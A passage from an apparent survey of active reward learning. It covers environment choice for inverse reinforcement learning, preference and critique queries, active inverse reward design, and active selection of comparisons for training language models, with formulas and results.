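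Which kind of query is better depends on how much effort each takes the expert. For a driver, a minute in a simulator may be less work than labelling nine unrelated snapshots of traffic. Cui and Niekum add that people aren't used to choosing the best action for a single state without context, so such answers may be less reliable as well as more tiring to give. None of the grid experiments measured this, because they used a simulated expert, for which every question is equally easy.

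The same trade-off arises when an agent already receives rewards and uses demonstrations only to explore faster. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) presents an algorithm for this setting, EARLY, which estimates how uncertain the agent's policy is over whole trajectories. It uses the estimate to decide when to request a demonstration and which one to request. The criteria of Brown and colleagues and of Bajgar and colleagues rank possible queries as if all took the same effort to answer, so a learner that can request either a single action or a trajectory would still need an estimate of the effort each requires.

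## Choosing or exploring the environment

The queries described so far all take place in one environment, where no number of answers can separate a reward from its potential-shaped versions. To tell them apart, the learner has to see the expert act under different dynamics. A researcher can often change the dynamics with little effort, for example by moving a wall in a maze, altering the friction in a simulator or adding a block to the table, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

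### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much a single environment leaves open. They assume an entropy-regularised expert, who values the reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. This expert's choices follow the formula for a noisily rational expert, except that the Q-values include the future bonuses. Suppose the learner has watched for so long that it has the policy $\pi$ and the dynamics exactly right. For any function $v$ of the state, there is then exactly one reward that explains the policy and makes $v(s)$ the value of each state:

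$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The expert's behaviour does not constrain $v$, and changing $v$ amounts to potential shaping. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy provides only $k-1$ independent numbers per state, because the probabilities add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain unknown however long the learner watches.

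The two-block world has two states and two actions, so two of its four reward values stay free. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\eta$ is 1, no demonstration there distinguishes the following two reward functions.

| State | Action | Reward for having a tower | Reward for preferred actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstacked | Stack | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unstacked | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Stacked | Wait | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stacked | Unstack | 1 | 0 |

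Under either reward, the expert stacks separate blocks 71% of the time and leaves a finished tower alone 71% of the time. Suppose that 80% of all moves fail and leave the blocks where they were. An expert who wants a tower then gains less from trying to stack, so the probability of trying drops to 66%. The second reward is given for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds, so an expert with that reward still tries 71% of the time. A few hundred observed choices would be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

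These two worlds together determine the reward up to a constant. Any other reward that fits both must differ from the true one by a shaping term in each world. The two terms must use the same potential because waiting has the same effect in both worlds, and this potential must be equal in the two states because stacking has different effects.

The argument also holds if only 20% of moves fail, but the expert would then stack 70.6% of the time under one reward and 71.1% under the other. Telling the two rewards apart would take tens of thousands of expert choices. A second environment can therefore be different enough to distinguish the rewards in theory but still be a poor place to ask for demonstrations.

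Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that a reward learned from two experts who share it transfers if the experts' dynamics satisfy a matrix rank condition and the learner has full access to both policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) extends this guarantee to learning from demonstrations and gives a condition under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. Neither paper lets the learner choose where the expert acts.

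### Setting the expert new tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) had already studied that choice for experts who never err. It considers a person who faces many tasks and, in each one, maximises the sum of a known reward specific to the task and an unknown reward $\theta$ that is the same in every task. For a self-driving car, the known reward might be for parallel parking, and the unknown reward might include not boxing in neighbouring cars. Both rewards depend only on the state. Two versions of $\theta$ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, so a learner that could set any task should be able to find $\theta$ up to a constant.

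Amin and colleagues use an artificial world to prove that a learner that chooses the tasks can find every state's reward to any desired accuracy. One reference state has a reward of 0 and no exit. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state. In each task, the learner changes the rewards of these other states by known amounts and sees whether the person stays. Suppose the learner knows only that a state's reward is between −1 and 1, and the true value is 0.3. With no change the person stays, so the reward is at least 0. When the learner subtracts 0.5 the person leaves, so the reward is at most 0.5. When it subtracts 0.25 the person stays, so the reward is at least 0.25. Each task halves the interval for all the states at once, so seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. The number of tasks grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for an accuracy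 of $\epsilon$ and doesn't depend on the number of states.

This is bisection again, as in the search for the top of a hill. It makes the strong assumptions that the learner sees the person's complete behaviour after each task and that the person makes no mistakes. One mistake would send the search into the wrong half of the interval. An earlier version of the proof leaves out the payments and changes only the environment.

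Amin and colleagues also analyse a learner that has no say in the tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy loses more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. After each mistake, the demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half. For a reward with $d$ parameters, the number of mistakes is at most

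$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

With ten parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of the number of tasks. In the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The learner may never identify the reward in this setting. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, without learning why the person acts that way. Its ignorance shows only when it makes a mistake on an unfamiliar task, and it learns something new from that mistake.

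### Building mazes that expose the learner's ignorance

Real environments offer less freedom than the artificial world of the proof, and a demonstration usually shows one route instead of a whole policy. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose from a given set of environments in which the states and the reward stay the same. Their criterion extends the idea of querying where the apprentice might do badly. For dynamics $T$, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its posterior over rewards, then selects the environment where even this policy has the highest regret:

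$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right]$$

An environment in which no policy can achieve anything has almost no regret, so the criterion tends not to select impossible tasks. Uncertainty about states that no good policy would visit also doesn't affect the choice. If the highest regret reaches zero, optimising the posterior mean reward produces optimal behaviour in every environment in the set.

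In their main illustration, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava, and the learner can add or move obstacles. The learner sees two of the expert's routes in each maze. If the maze never changes, the expert always visits the same goal, so the learner has no evidence that the other two exist. The learner located all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds by blocking the way to goals it had already found. Learning from randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals in the example shown.

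For continuous problems, where sampling from a posterior takes too much computation, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate a separate reward from each environment's demonstrations and a joint reward from all the demonstrations. They next choose the environment where the joint estimate performs worst, as judged by the separate estimates. They tested this version on a continuous maze and three simulated bodies, with 50 expert trajectories per method. The table gives performance in ten new environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

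| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Learned reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Varying the environments clearly helped on the three bodies. Choosing them showed a benefit only in the maze and the swimmer, and the differences on the other two bodies are within the margin of error. Swimming was so insensitive to gravity and body shape that a copied policy did better than any learned reward. In the maze, extra demonstrations from a single environment did not significantly improve the results, as the theory of ambiguity would suggest. The method's main drawback is its computing time, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of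 rounds.

### Measuring what an environment can reveal

Kleine Buening and colleagues give no bound on the number of demonstrations their method needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide one, and to their knowledge it is the first for choosing dynamics in order to learn a transferable reward. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner selects one environment from a finite set and sees $m$ expert trajectories of $H$ steps. It then aims for a reward whose optimal policy loses as little as possible in the worst environment of the set. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

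- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner has the dynamics of every environment.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$ of limited size.
- The expert is entropy-regularised and optimal, and the learner has the correct $\eta$.

If the third assumption fails, the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

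Let $V^{*}_P(\theta)$ be the highest value, including the bonuses for randomness, that anyone can achieve under dynamics $P$ with reward weights $\theta$. Villin and colleagues define the information that the environment provides as the curvature of this function:

$$\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_{\theta}\, V^{*}_P(\theta)$$

The slope of $V^{*}_P$ gives how much of each feature the optimal policy collects in total. The curvature therefore measures how quickly optimal behaviour changes when the reward changes. For example, suppose an expert with $\eta = 1$ chooses once between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward $\theta$. If $p$ is the probability of the second action, the curvature is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $\theta$ is 0 but only 0.018 when $\theta$ is 4. At $\theta = 4$ the expert takes the second action 98% of the time, and a slightly different $\theta$ would hardly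 affect the choice.

With several weights, $\mathcal{H}_P$ is a matrix, and the curvature depends on the direction in which the weights change. Some directions have zero curvature, including those that correspond to potential shaping or to rewards in states the expert can't reach. No number of demonstrations under $P$ would help estimate the reward along these directions. The directions perpendicular to all of them form the environment's identifiable subspace. The curvature within this subspace depends on the expert's reward, but the subspace itself doesn't, so the learner can compute it before the first demonstration. Combining the subspaces of all available environments gives everything the learner could find out about the reward from them, and $d_U$ is the dimension of the combined subspace.

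### Picking the environment with most left to reveal

Information adds up over rounds. Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be the sum of the curvature matrices of the environments used in the first $k$ rounds. The information gain of an environment is the largest ratio, over all identifiable directions $v$, between what it would reveal and what the learner already has:

$$g_k(P) = \max_{v}\, \frac{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^{\top}\mathcal{H}_k\, v}$$

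For example, suppose demonstrations have provided 10 units of information in one direction and 0.5 in another. An environment that offers 2 units in the first direction has a gain of 2/10 = 0.2, while one that offers 0.3 units in the second has a gain of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the learner should pick the second environment.

Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is accurate enough, the loss in any environment in the set is at most that environment's information gain times a factor shared by all the environments. The learner therefore queries the environment where the upper bound on its loss is highest when it chooses the one with the highest gain.

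There is a circularity in this rule. The curvature depends on the expert's reward, which the learner doesn't have, and a poor estimate could make an uninformative environment look useful. The algorithm therefore works in two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it cycles through the environments in turn, a procedure known as round-robin.
2. It estimates the weights by looking for a reward under which optimal behaviour would gain as little as possible over the demonstrations.
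3. It computes each environment's gain with the estimated weights and selects the environment with the highest one.
4. It adds the new demonstrations, updates the estimate and returns to step 3.

The last two steps need little computation beyond the estimation itself because they reuse policies the algorithm has already computed. But environment design requires new planning for every candidate environment and every earlier round.

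### Two guarantees of transfer

The first theorem covers the environments in the set. It requires that the warm-up has gathered enough information in every identifiable direction, that it took no more than half the rounds, and that the number of trajectories per round isn't too large. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the loss in every environment is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_{*}\, d_U}{nm}$$

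apart from logarithmic factors. The effective dimension $d_{*}$ is at least $d_U/\eta$ and grows when random transitions make the demonstrations noisier. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound.

The number of environments doesn't appear in this rate, although it affects the length of the warm-up. Ordinary round-robin has a similar bound with the number of environments in place of $d_U$. If one environment in a thousand is informative and the rest repeat each other, round-robin returns to the informative one only once in a thousand rounds. But both bounds are upper limits, so the proof doesn't show that round-robin must do worse. When there are fewer environments than identifiable directions, round-robin has the better bound.

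The second theorem covers environments outside the set. For any dynamics $P$, the loss is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_{*}\, d_U}{nm} + g_{\perp}(P)\,B_{\theta}^2$$

again without logarithmic factors. Here $B_{\theta}$ is the limit on the size of the weights, and $g_{\perp}(P)$ is the curvature of the new environment in directions that no environment in the set reveals. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations. The second doesn't, and only a better set of environments can reduce it. If the new environment depends on nothing outside the identifiable subspace, the second term is zero.

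The warm-up condition is very hard to meet. With ten-step episodes, features of length at most 1, $\eta = 1$, ten identifiable directions and 95% confidence, it could not hold before about two million demonstrations, even if each one provided the most information mathematically possible. The information required grows with the fourth power of the episode's length, because the curvature can change faster with the weights when episodes are long, and the proof has to hold in the worst case. Villin and colleagues simply used a third of the budget for the warm-up in their experiments, and also tried leaving it out.

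### Results on random worlds and mazes

In the first experiments, each set contained ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner saw 100 demonstrations. When the ten environments were equivalent, so that a reward learned in one transferred perfectly to the others, choosing between them did not help, and copying the expert worked about as well as learning a reward. As the environments became more diverse, methods that used only one of them stopped improving.

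Villin and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst-case loss multiplied by 100. The environments in a uniformly diverse set all differ strongly from one another, while in an arbitrarily diverse set some are near-duplicates and others are isolated.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
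| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, using several environments made a large difference, but choosing between them added little. The active rule selected all ten about equally often, much like round-robin. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, it concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred well to the others. Round-robin took so many demonstrations from near-duplicate environments that it barely beat a policy copied from one environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward almost certainly had more than ten identifiable directions, so the comparison of bounds would not have predicted the advantage of active choice here.

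The second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. With 20 trajectories, active choice without a warm-up matched the worst-case loss of round-robin with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

The warm-up did not help because a third of the budget was only about 33 rounds, too few to visit even half of the 100 mazes, and many of those visits went to mazes that revealed little. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may already explore as a warm-up would, since an environment that reveals a completely unexplored direction has a very high gain. This fits the mathematics of the identifiable subspace, because the learner can still tell which directions its demonstrations have not covered even when a wrong reward estimate distorts the size of the curvature. The proof can't yet use this, because it bounds the error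 only once the estimate is close to the truth.

The active rule often selected mazes that nobody could solve. Such mazes can still be informative. If walls cut off all three goals but leave an open area around the start, an entropy-regularised expert wanders at random, whereas an expert who cared about any of the reachable cells would favour some directions over others. The random walk therefore shows that all these cells have the same reward, which is useful in every other maze that contains them. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed unsolvable mazes as providing no information, and they were right about the goals, whose locations the random walk does not reveal.

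This evidence is reliable only if the model of the expert is accurate. A person who sees that the goals are out of reach may stand still or give up, and the learner would infer that the person likes that cell. The experiments didn't test this, because the simulated expert followed the assumed model exactly. They also used only small worlds where the learner could compute policies without approximation.

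### When the learner must discover the dynamics

A learner needs an environment's dynamics or a simulator to work out what an expert would do there. Without either, it can misinterpret even perfect advice. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of four paths that lead to different objects, including a treasure and a carrot. An expert who recommends the path to the carrot may like carrots, or may prefer the treasure but consider its path too difficult. The learner can't tell which is true until it finds out how difficult the paths are.

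According to Lindner and colleagues, the first formal analysis of this problem is *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, by Metelli and colleagues (2021). It assumes a generative model, which lets the learner pick any state and action and returns a random next state together with the expert's action. The analysis covers the whole set of feasible rewards, meaning all those for which the expert's policy is optimal, and splits the error into two parts. In the version of Lindner and colleagues for episodes of $H$ steps, every feasible reward $r$ has a counterpart $\hat r$ among the rewards that fit the estimates, with

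$$|r_h(s,a) - \hat{r}_h(s,a)| \leq A_h(s,a)\,|\pi_h(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}_h(a \mid s)| + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\,|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)|$$

Hats mark estimates, and $h$ is the time step. The first term is the error in the expert's policy, weighted by $A_h(s,a)$, the disadvantage of an action the expert avoids. The second term is the error in the dynamics, weighted by the value of the possible next states.

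With a generative model, the learner can reduce both errors by sampling every state and action equally often. Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2\, |S|\,|A|}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and logarithmic factors are again left out. If the reward doesn't change with the time step, one factor of $H$ disappears, which matches the rate that Metelli and colleagues found for discounted problems.

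A robot, however, can't jump to an arbitrary state. It has to get there through its own actions, whose effects may be unknown. AceIRL, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, starts every episode in the same state and learns only about the states it visits. In each of these, it observes the effect of its action and the expert's recommendation. It assumes finitely many states and actions and an optimal expert, but needs no prior over rewards.

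A simple version keeps an upper limit on the reward error for each state, action and time step, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. It treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans a route to maximise it. The full version predicts how much a planned batch of episodes would reduce the uncertainty, instead of exploring where it is currently highest. It also ignores uncertainty that affects only policies too poor to be optimal. Finding the best exploration policy is then a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

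Both versions have the same worst-case bound as uniform sampling with a generative model, so having to reach states by taking actions, rather than sampling them directly, does not increase the order of the bound. For the full version, Lindner and colleagues prove a second bound, which is lower when the best action is clearly better than the others and the learner updates its exploration policy often.

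The following table gives the average number of samples each method needed to bring the regret below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policy. For the first two problems, AceIRL updated its exploration policy after every 50 episodes.

| Problem | Uniform sampling, generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
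| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random worlds | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

Planned exploration helped most where interesting states lay at the end of long paths. It made no difference on the grid and in the random worlds, where random exploration soon reaches every state. On the four paths, the simple version was worse than random exploration, and the full version lost most of its advantage when it updated its policy only every 200 episodes. Although the bounds are the same, learning by exploring the environment took about six times as many samples as using the generative model on both harder problems.

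AceIRL doesn't resolve the ambiguity of a single environment. Its guarantee compares the recovered rewards with the set of all feasible ones, which always includes the constant reward, and the choice within that set depends on which inverse reinforcement learning algorithm the user picks. AceIRL also doesn't account for the expert's time. Every sample includes a recommendation, so on the four paths an expert would have to give nearly 11,000 of them, whereas PAC-EIG often needed only tens of answers on grids whose dynamics it was given. Many of AceIRL's samples are repeated visits that serve mainly to estimate the dynamics, which doesn't require an expert.

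## Asking for comparisons and critiques instead of demonstrations

Most of the queries described so far need an expert who can perform the task. Many people cannot steer a robot arm with many joints or carry out an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and they also struggle to rate such movements numerically. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the learner therefore shows a person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer.

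### Learning from a choice between two trajectories

The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from the nearest other car. The person is noisily rational, as before, but now chooses between whole trajectories:

$$P(\xi_A \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\xi_A) - R(\xi_B))}}$$

After each answer, the learner updates its posterior over $w$ as it would after a demonstration.

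A comparison with two possible answers gives at most 1 bit of information. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely rewards takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits, so the learner needs at least 10 comparisons, even if the person never errs and each question splits the remaining rewards in half. A single demonstration can give several bits. If the 1,000 rewards lead to eight different routes, with 125 rewards for each, watching the expert once gives 3 bits, and seven comparisons could then separate the remaining 125 rewards. If the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, a comparison gives at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises from 10 comparisons to about 19. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, accept this loss because comparisons are much easier for people, and add questions about the features to make up for some of it.

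Comparisons can separate a reward from its potential-shaped versions, which no number of demonstrations can do. Take the three-block state where a sits on b and c lies on the floor, and suppose the person compares two one-step clips, one of moving c onto a and one of waiting. Under the stack reward both steps earn 0, so the model predicts an even split. Under the reward shaped by tower height, the move earns 0.7 and waiting earns −0.2, so the model predicts that the person will choose the move 71% of the time. The comparison distinguishes the two rewards only if the person judges nothing beyond the clip. A real person may well prefer the move because it completes the tower, and the learner would then take the answer as evidence for the shaped reward.

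### Questions that nobody can answer

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that removes the most volume from the set of possible rewards. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate $w$ by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer. Before rescaling, the products add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. The Stanford AI Lab's post *batch active preference learning* gives the rule as

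$$\max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B}\; \min\left\{1 - \mathbb{E}_w[P(\xi_A \mid w)],\; 1 - \mathbb{E}_w[P(\xi_B \mid w)]\right\}$$

The two volumes add up to 1, so the rule's best possible value is 1/2, which occurs when the learner gives each answer a probability of 50%. This resembles bisection. In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues found that the rule led to the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

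However, a prediction can be even either because half of the candidate rewards clearly favour one trajectory and half the other, or because every candidate makes both choices equally likely. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that showing the same trajectory twice achieves the maximum volume removal score of 1/2, although the answer reveals nothing. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck at one that scores lower but is more useful.

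They instead maximise the expected information gain, which Reward-EIG estimates for demonstrations. For a comparison, this is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. The person's uncertainty is high when the options are nearly equal, so the rule selects questions whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can easily give. It takes about as much computation as volume removal.

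Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. For a numerical version, suppose the user's ideal speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, and the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second of deviation from it.

| Question | Volume removed | Chance of a correct answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
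| 5 or 5 m/s? | 1/2 | No correct answer | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 1/2 | 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s? | 1/2 | 93% | 0.76 bits |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. At 0.007 bits each, separating 1,000 rewards would take about 1,400 answers.

The learner can also let the person reply "about equal". In the model of Bıyık and colleagues, a parameter $\delta$ sets the smallest difference in reward a person notices. With $\delta = 1$ and two equally good trajectories, the person gives this reply 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. In simulations, the extra option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning under both rules. The "about equal" replies were themselves informative in three of the four tasks, since they show that two trajectories have similar rewards.

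Finally, the learner can subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its cost. Bıyık and colleagues' proof that this is the best time to stop considers only lists of questions fixed in advance. When the learner can choose a question after hearing the previous answer, two questions may be worth their combined cost even if neither is worth asking alone. For example, the first answer might show which follow-up question would be informative.

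### What people reported

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations, one of a car and one of a machine that tosses objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in a mixed order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among those questions, and the difference was significant in both simulations. At the end of each simulation, participants compared the behaviour that the two learned rewards produced, and significantly preferred the behaviour from the reward learned with information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

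These results concern reported effort and satisfaction. They don't show how many fewer questions a person would need to answer under the better rule, because every participant answered the same number for each rule. The researchers also couldn't count participants' mistakes without knowing their true rewards. The error counts come from 100 simulated users, who made fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on volume-removal questions, and slightly fewer than on random ones. But these users erred exactly as the choice model predicts, which favours the information-gain rule because it uses the same model to avoid near-ties.

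People also have to wait while the learner searches for its next question. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) shortens the wait by generating several questions at once. The highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical, so its best method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one. According to the Stanford AI Lab, batches of ten cut the time per question by a factor of 15 to 50, and the method learned the differing preferences of ten human participants.

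### Marking the good and bad parts

Two trajectories are hard to compare when they contain different mistakes. In Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), the learner shows a person a single trajectory, and the person divides it into good and bad segments. Every action in a good segment counts as optimal, and every action in a bad one as suboptimal. The model sets the probability of a "good" label to the probability that a noisily rational expert would choose the action, and the probability of a "bad" label to 1 minus that.

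The model treats approving of an action like choosing it, although a person can approve of several actions and choose only one. When three blocks lie on the floor, six moves are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of at most 1/6 of being labelled good. A single "good" label then counts as evidence that the other five moves are worse, even though the person has said nothing about them.

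To choose a trajectory to show, the learner samples rewards from its posterior and generates optimal trajectories for them. Each candidate is therefore optimal for a single reward, which makes it easier for a person to follow than a sequence of individually informative actions. For each step of a candidate, the learner estimates how far each possible label would shift the posterior and weights that shift by the label's probability. It then adds up the weighted shifts, discounting later steps.

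A critique of eight steps can provide up to 8 bits of information, and in Cui and Niekum's 8 × 8 grids the expert needed only two cuts on average to label all eight steps. They compared critiques with the policy-entropy criterion of Lopes and colleagues, for which the expert gave eight separate demonstrations per round. With 48 features, critiques led to worse policies than the demonstrations at first, but the gap had nearly closed by the twelfth round. Relative to labelling effort, critiques did better throughout.

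The effort measure counts one cut as equal to one demonstration. A person who makes two cuts still has to judge all eight steps, so the real saving may be smaller. The experiments can't show whether it is, because a program with the true reward did the labelling. Noisy labels led to worse policies, although lowering $\eta$ recovered some of the loss.

A learner can ask more than one kind of question. In a robotics thesis, Callaghan (2024) investigates an agent that uses information gain to choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad critiques.

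### Comparing candidate reward functions

Designers often write a reward, watch what the agent does and revise the reward until the behaviour looks right. This ensures good behaviour only in the situations they have tried. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its designer, Alice, penalises price and stopovers until the agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly picked one, and it next books a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid to avoid.

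Their method replaces the revisions with questions. The learner offers a small set of candidate rewards, and the designer chooses the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. If $\pi_w$ is the policy that an agent would follow under candidate $w$, and $r^{*}$ is the true reward, the designer chooses $w$ with probability

$$P(w \mid r^{*}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi_w}[r^{*}(\xi)]\right)$$

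where $\beta$ plays the part of $\eta$. The learner selects the set with the highest expected information gain. In Alice's case, it could offer two rewards that both ignore stopovers, one of which leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals her dislike of flying at night.

Asking about inferior options can give much more information than asking only for the best one. A designer who picks the best of five candidates gives at most $\log_2 5 = 2.3$ bits, while enough pairwise comparisons reveal the full order, which gives up to $\log_2 120 = 6.9$ bits. But choosing between two candidates reveals nothing if they lead to the same behaviour in the training environment. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks.

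Mindermann and colleagues also let the designer set the weights of one or a few features, for instance with sliders, while the learner fixes the other weights at informative values. One such question covers hundreds of rewards, and the designer doesn't have to read through them.

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on a set of 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 grid, each with 20 features and a million possible true rewards. A simulated designer answered up to 20 questions, and the researchers then measured regret in new environments. Actively chosen sets of five candidates led to substantially lower regret than random sets. The advantage grew as the uncertainty narrowed, because a random question was then unlikely to address what remained. They left tests with people to future work, including a test of their assumption that people choose more accurately from small sets.

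### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models use the same choice model with responses in place of trajectories. A person or another model chooses between two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns scores that predict these choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

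In *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the learner chooses pairs of responses by their Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. For a reward with one feature, a pair that differs by $d$ in that feature contributes $d^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the first response. If the feature's weight is 1, this is 0 for identical responses, 0.44 for a difference of 2.4 and only 0.005 for a difference of 10. The best pair is one where the person picks the better response about 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues compare an extreme mismatch to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Two versions of their approach did best among eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models.

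Other studies report gains over random selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on actively selected comparisons and used them to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. At all three labelling budgets, the picks scored higher than those of five alternatives, including a reward model trained on random comparisons. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used labels for the individual steps of a solution, which resemble critiques more than comparisons. Training on 256,000 actively selected examples consistently gave better results than training on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million.

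In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models respond to each prompt and tested nine ways of choosing two responses to compare. Their two new rules select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, allowing for uncertainty in the predictions. These rules did better than random selection and three established active methods, and matched or beat fixed selection schemes with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. One of the established methods picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, so uncertainty alone was not the best guide to useful training data.

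Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result for active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, on responses that each model generated during its own training. The active method first kept the prompts with the most varied responses, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. With Qwen3-1.7B, it had no significant advantage over random pairs, and it did worse when GPT-5-mini supplied the answers. When GPT-5 models judged the larger Qwen2.5-7B, random selection remained competitive. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with the active method.

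Active selection did help when training was unstable. On a harmlessness task with random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points of accuracy on general benchmarks, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models, and active selection never meaningfully increased how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses. That measure can also be misleading, since with a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks.

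Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and its first step has the same weakness as action entropy in the jail. A request for a poem allows many different responses, so it ranks highly even if the learner can already predict which poem the person would prefer. Their own explanation is that a model's current responses are informative enough for random pairs to work well. This would fit Villin and colleagues' finding that choosing between environments added little when all were about equally useful. Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different ability, so choosing well could help more. But their selection rules and judges also differed from those of Oh and colleagues, so the variety of responses may not be the whole explanation.

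## Active questions in relational domains

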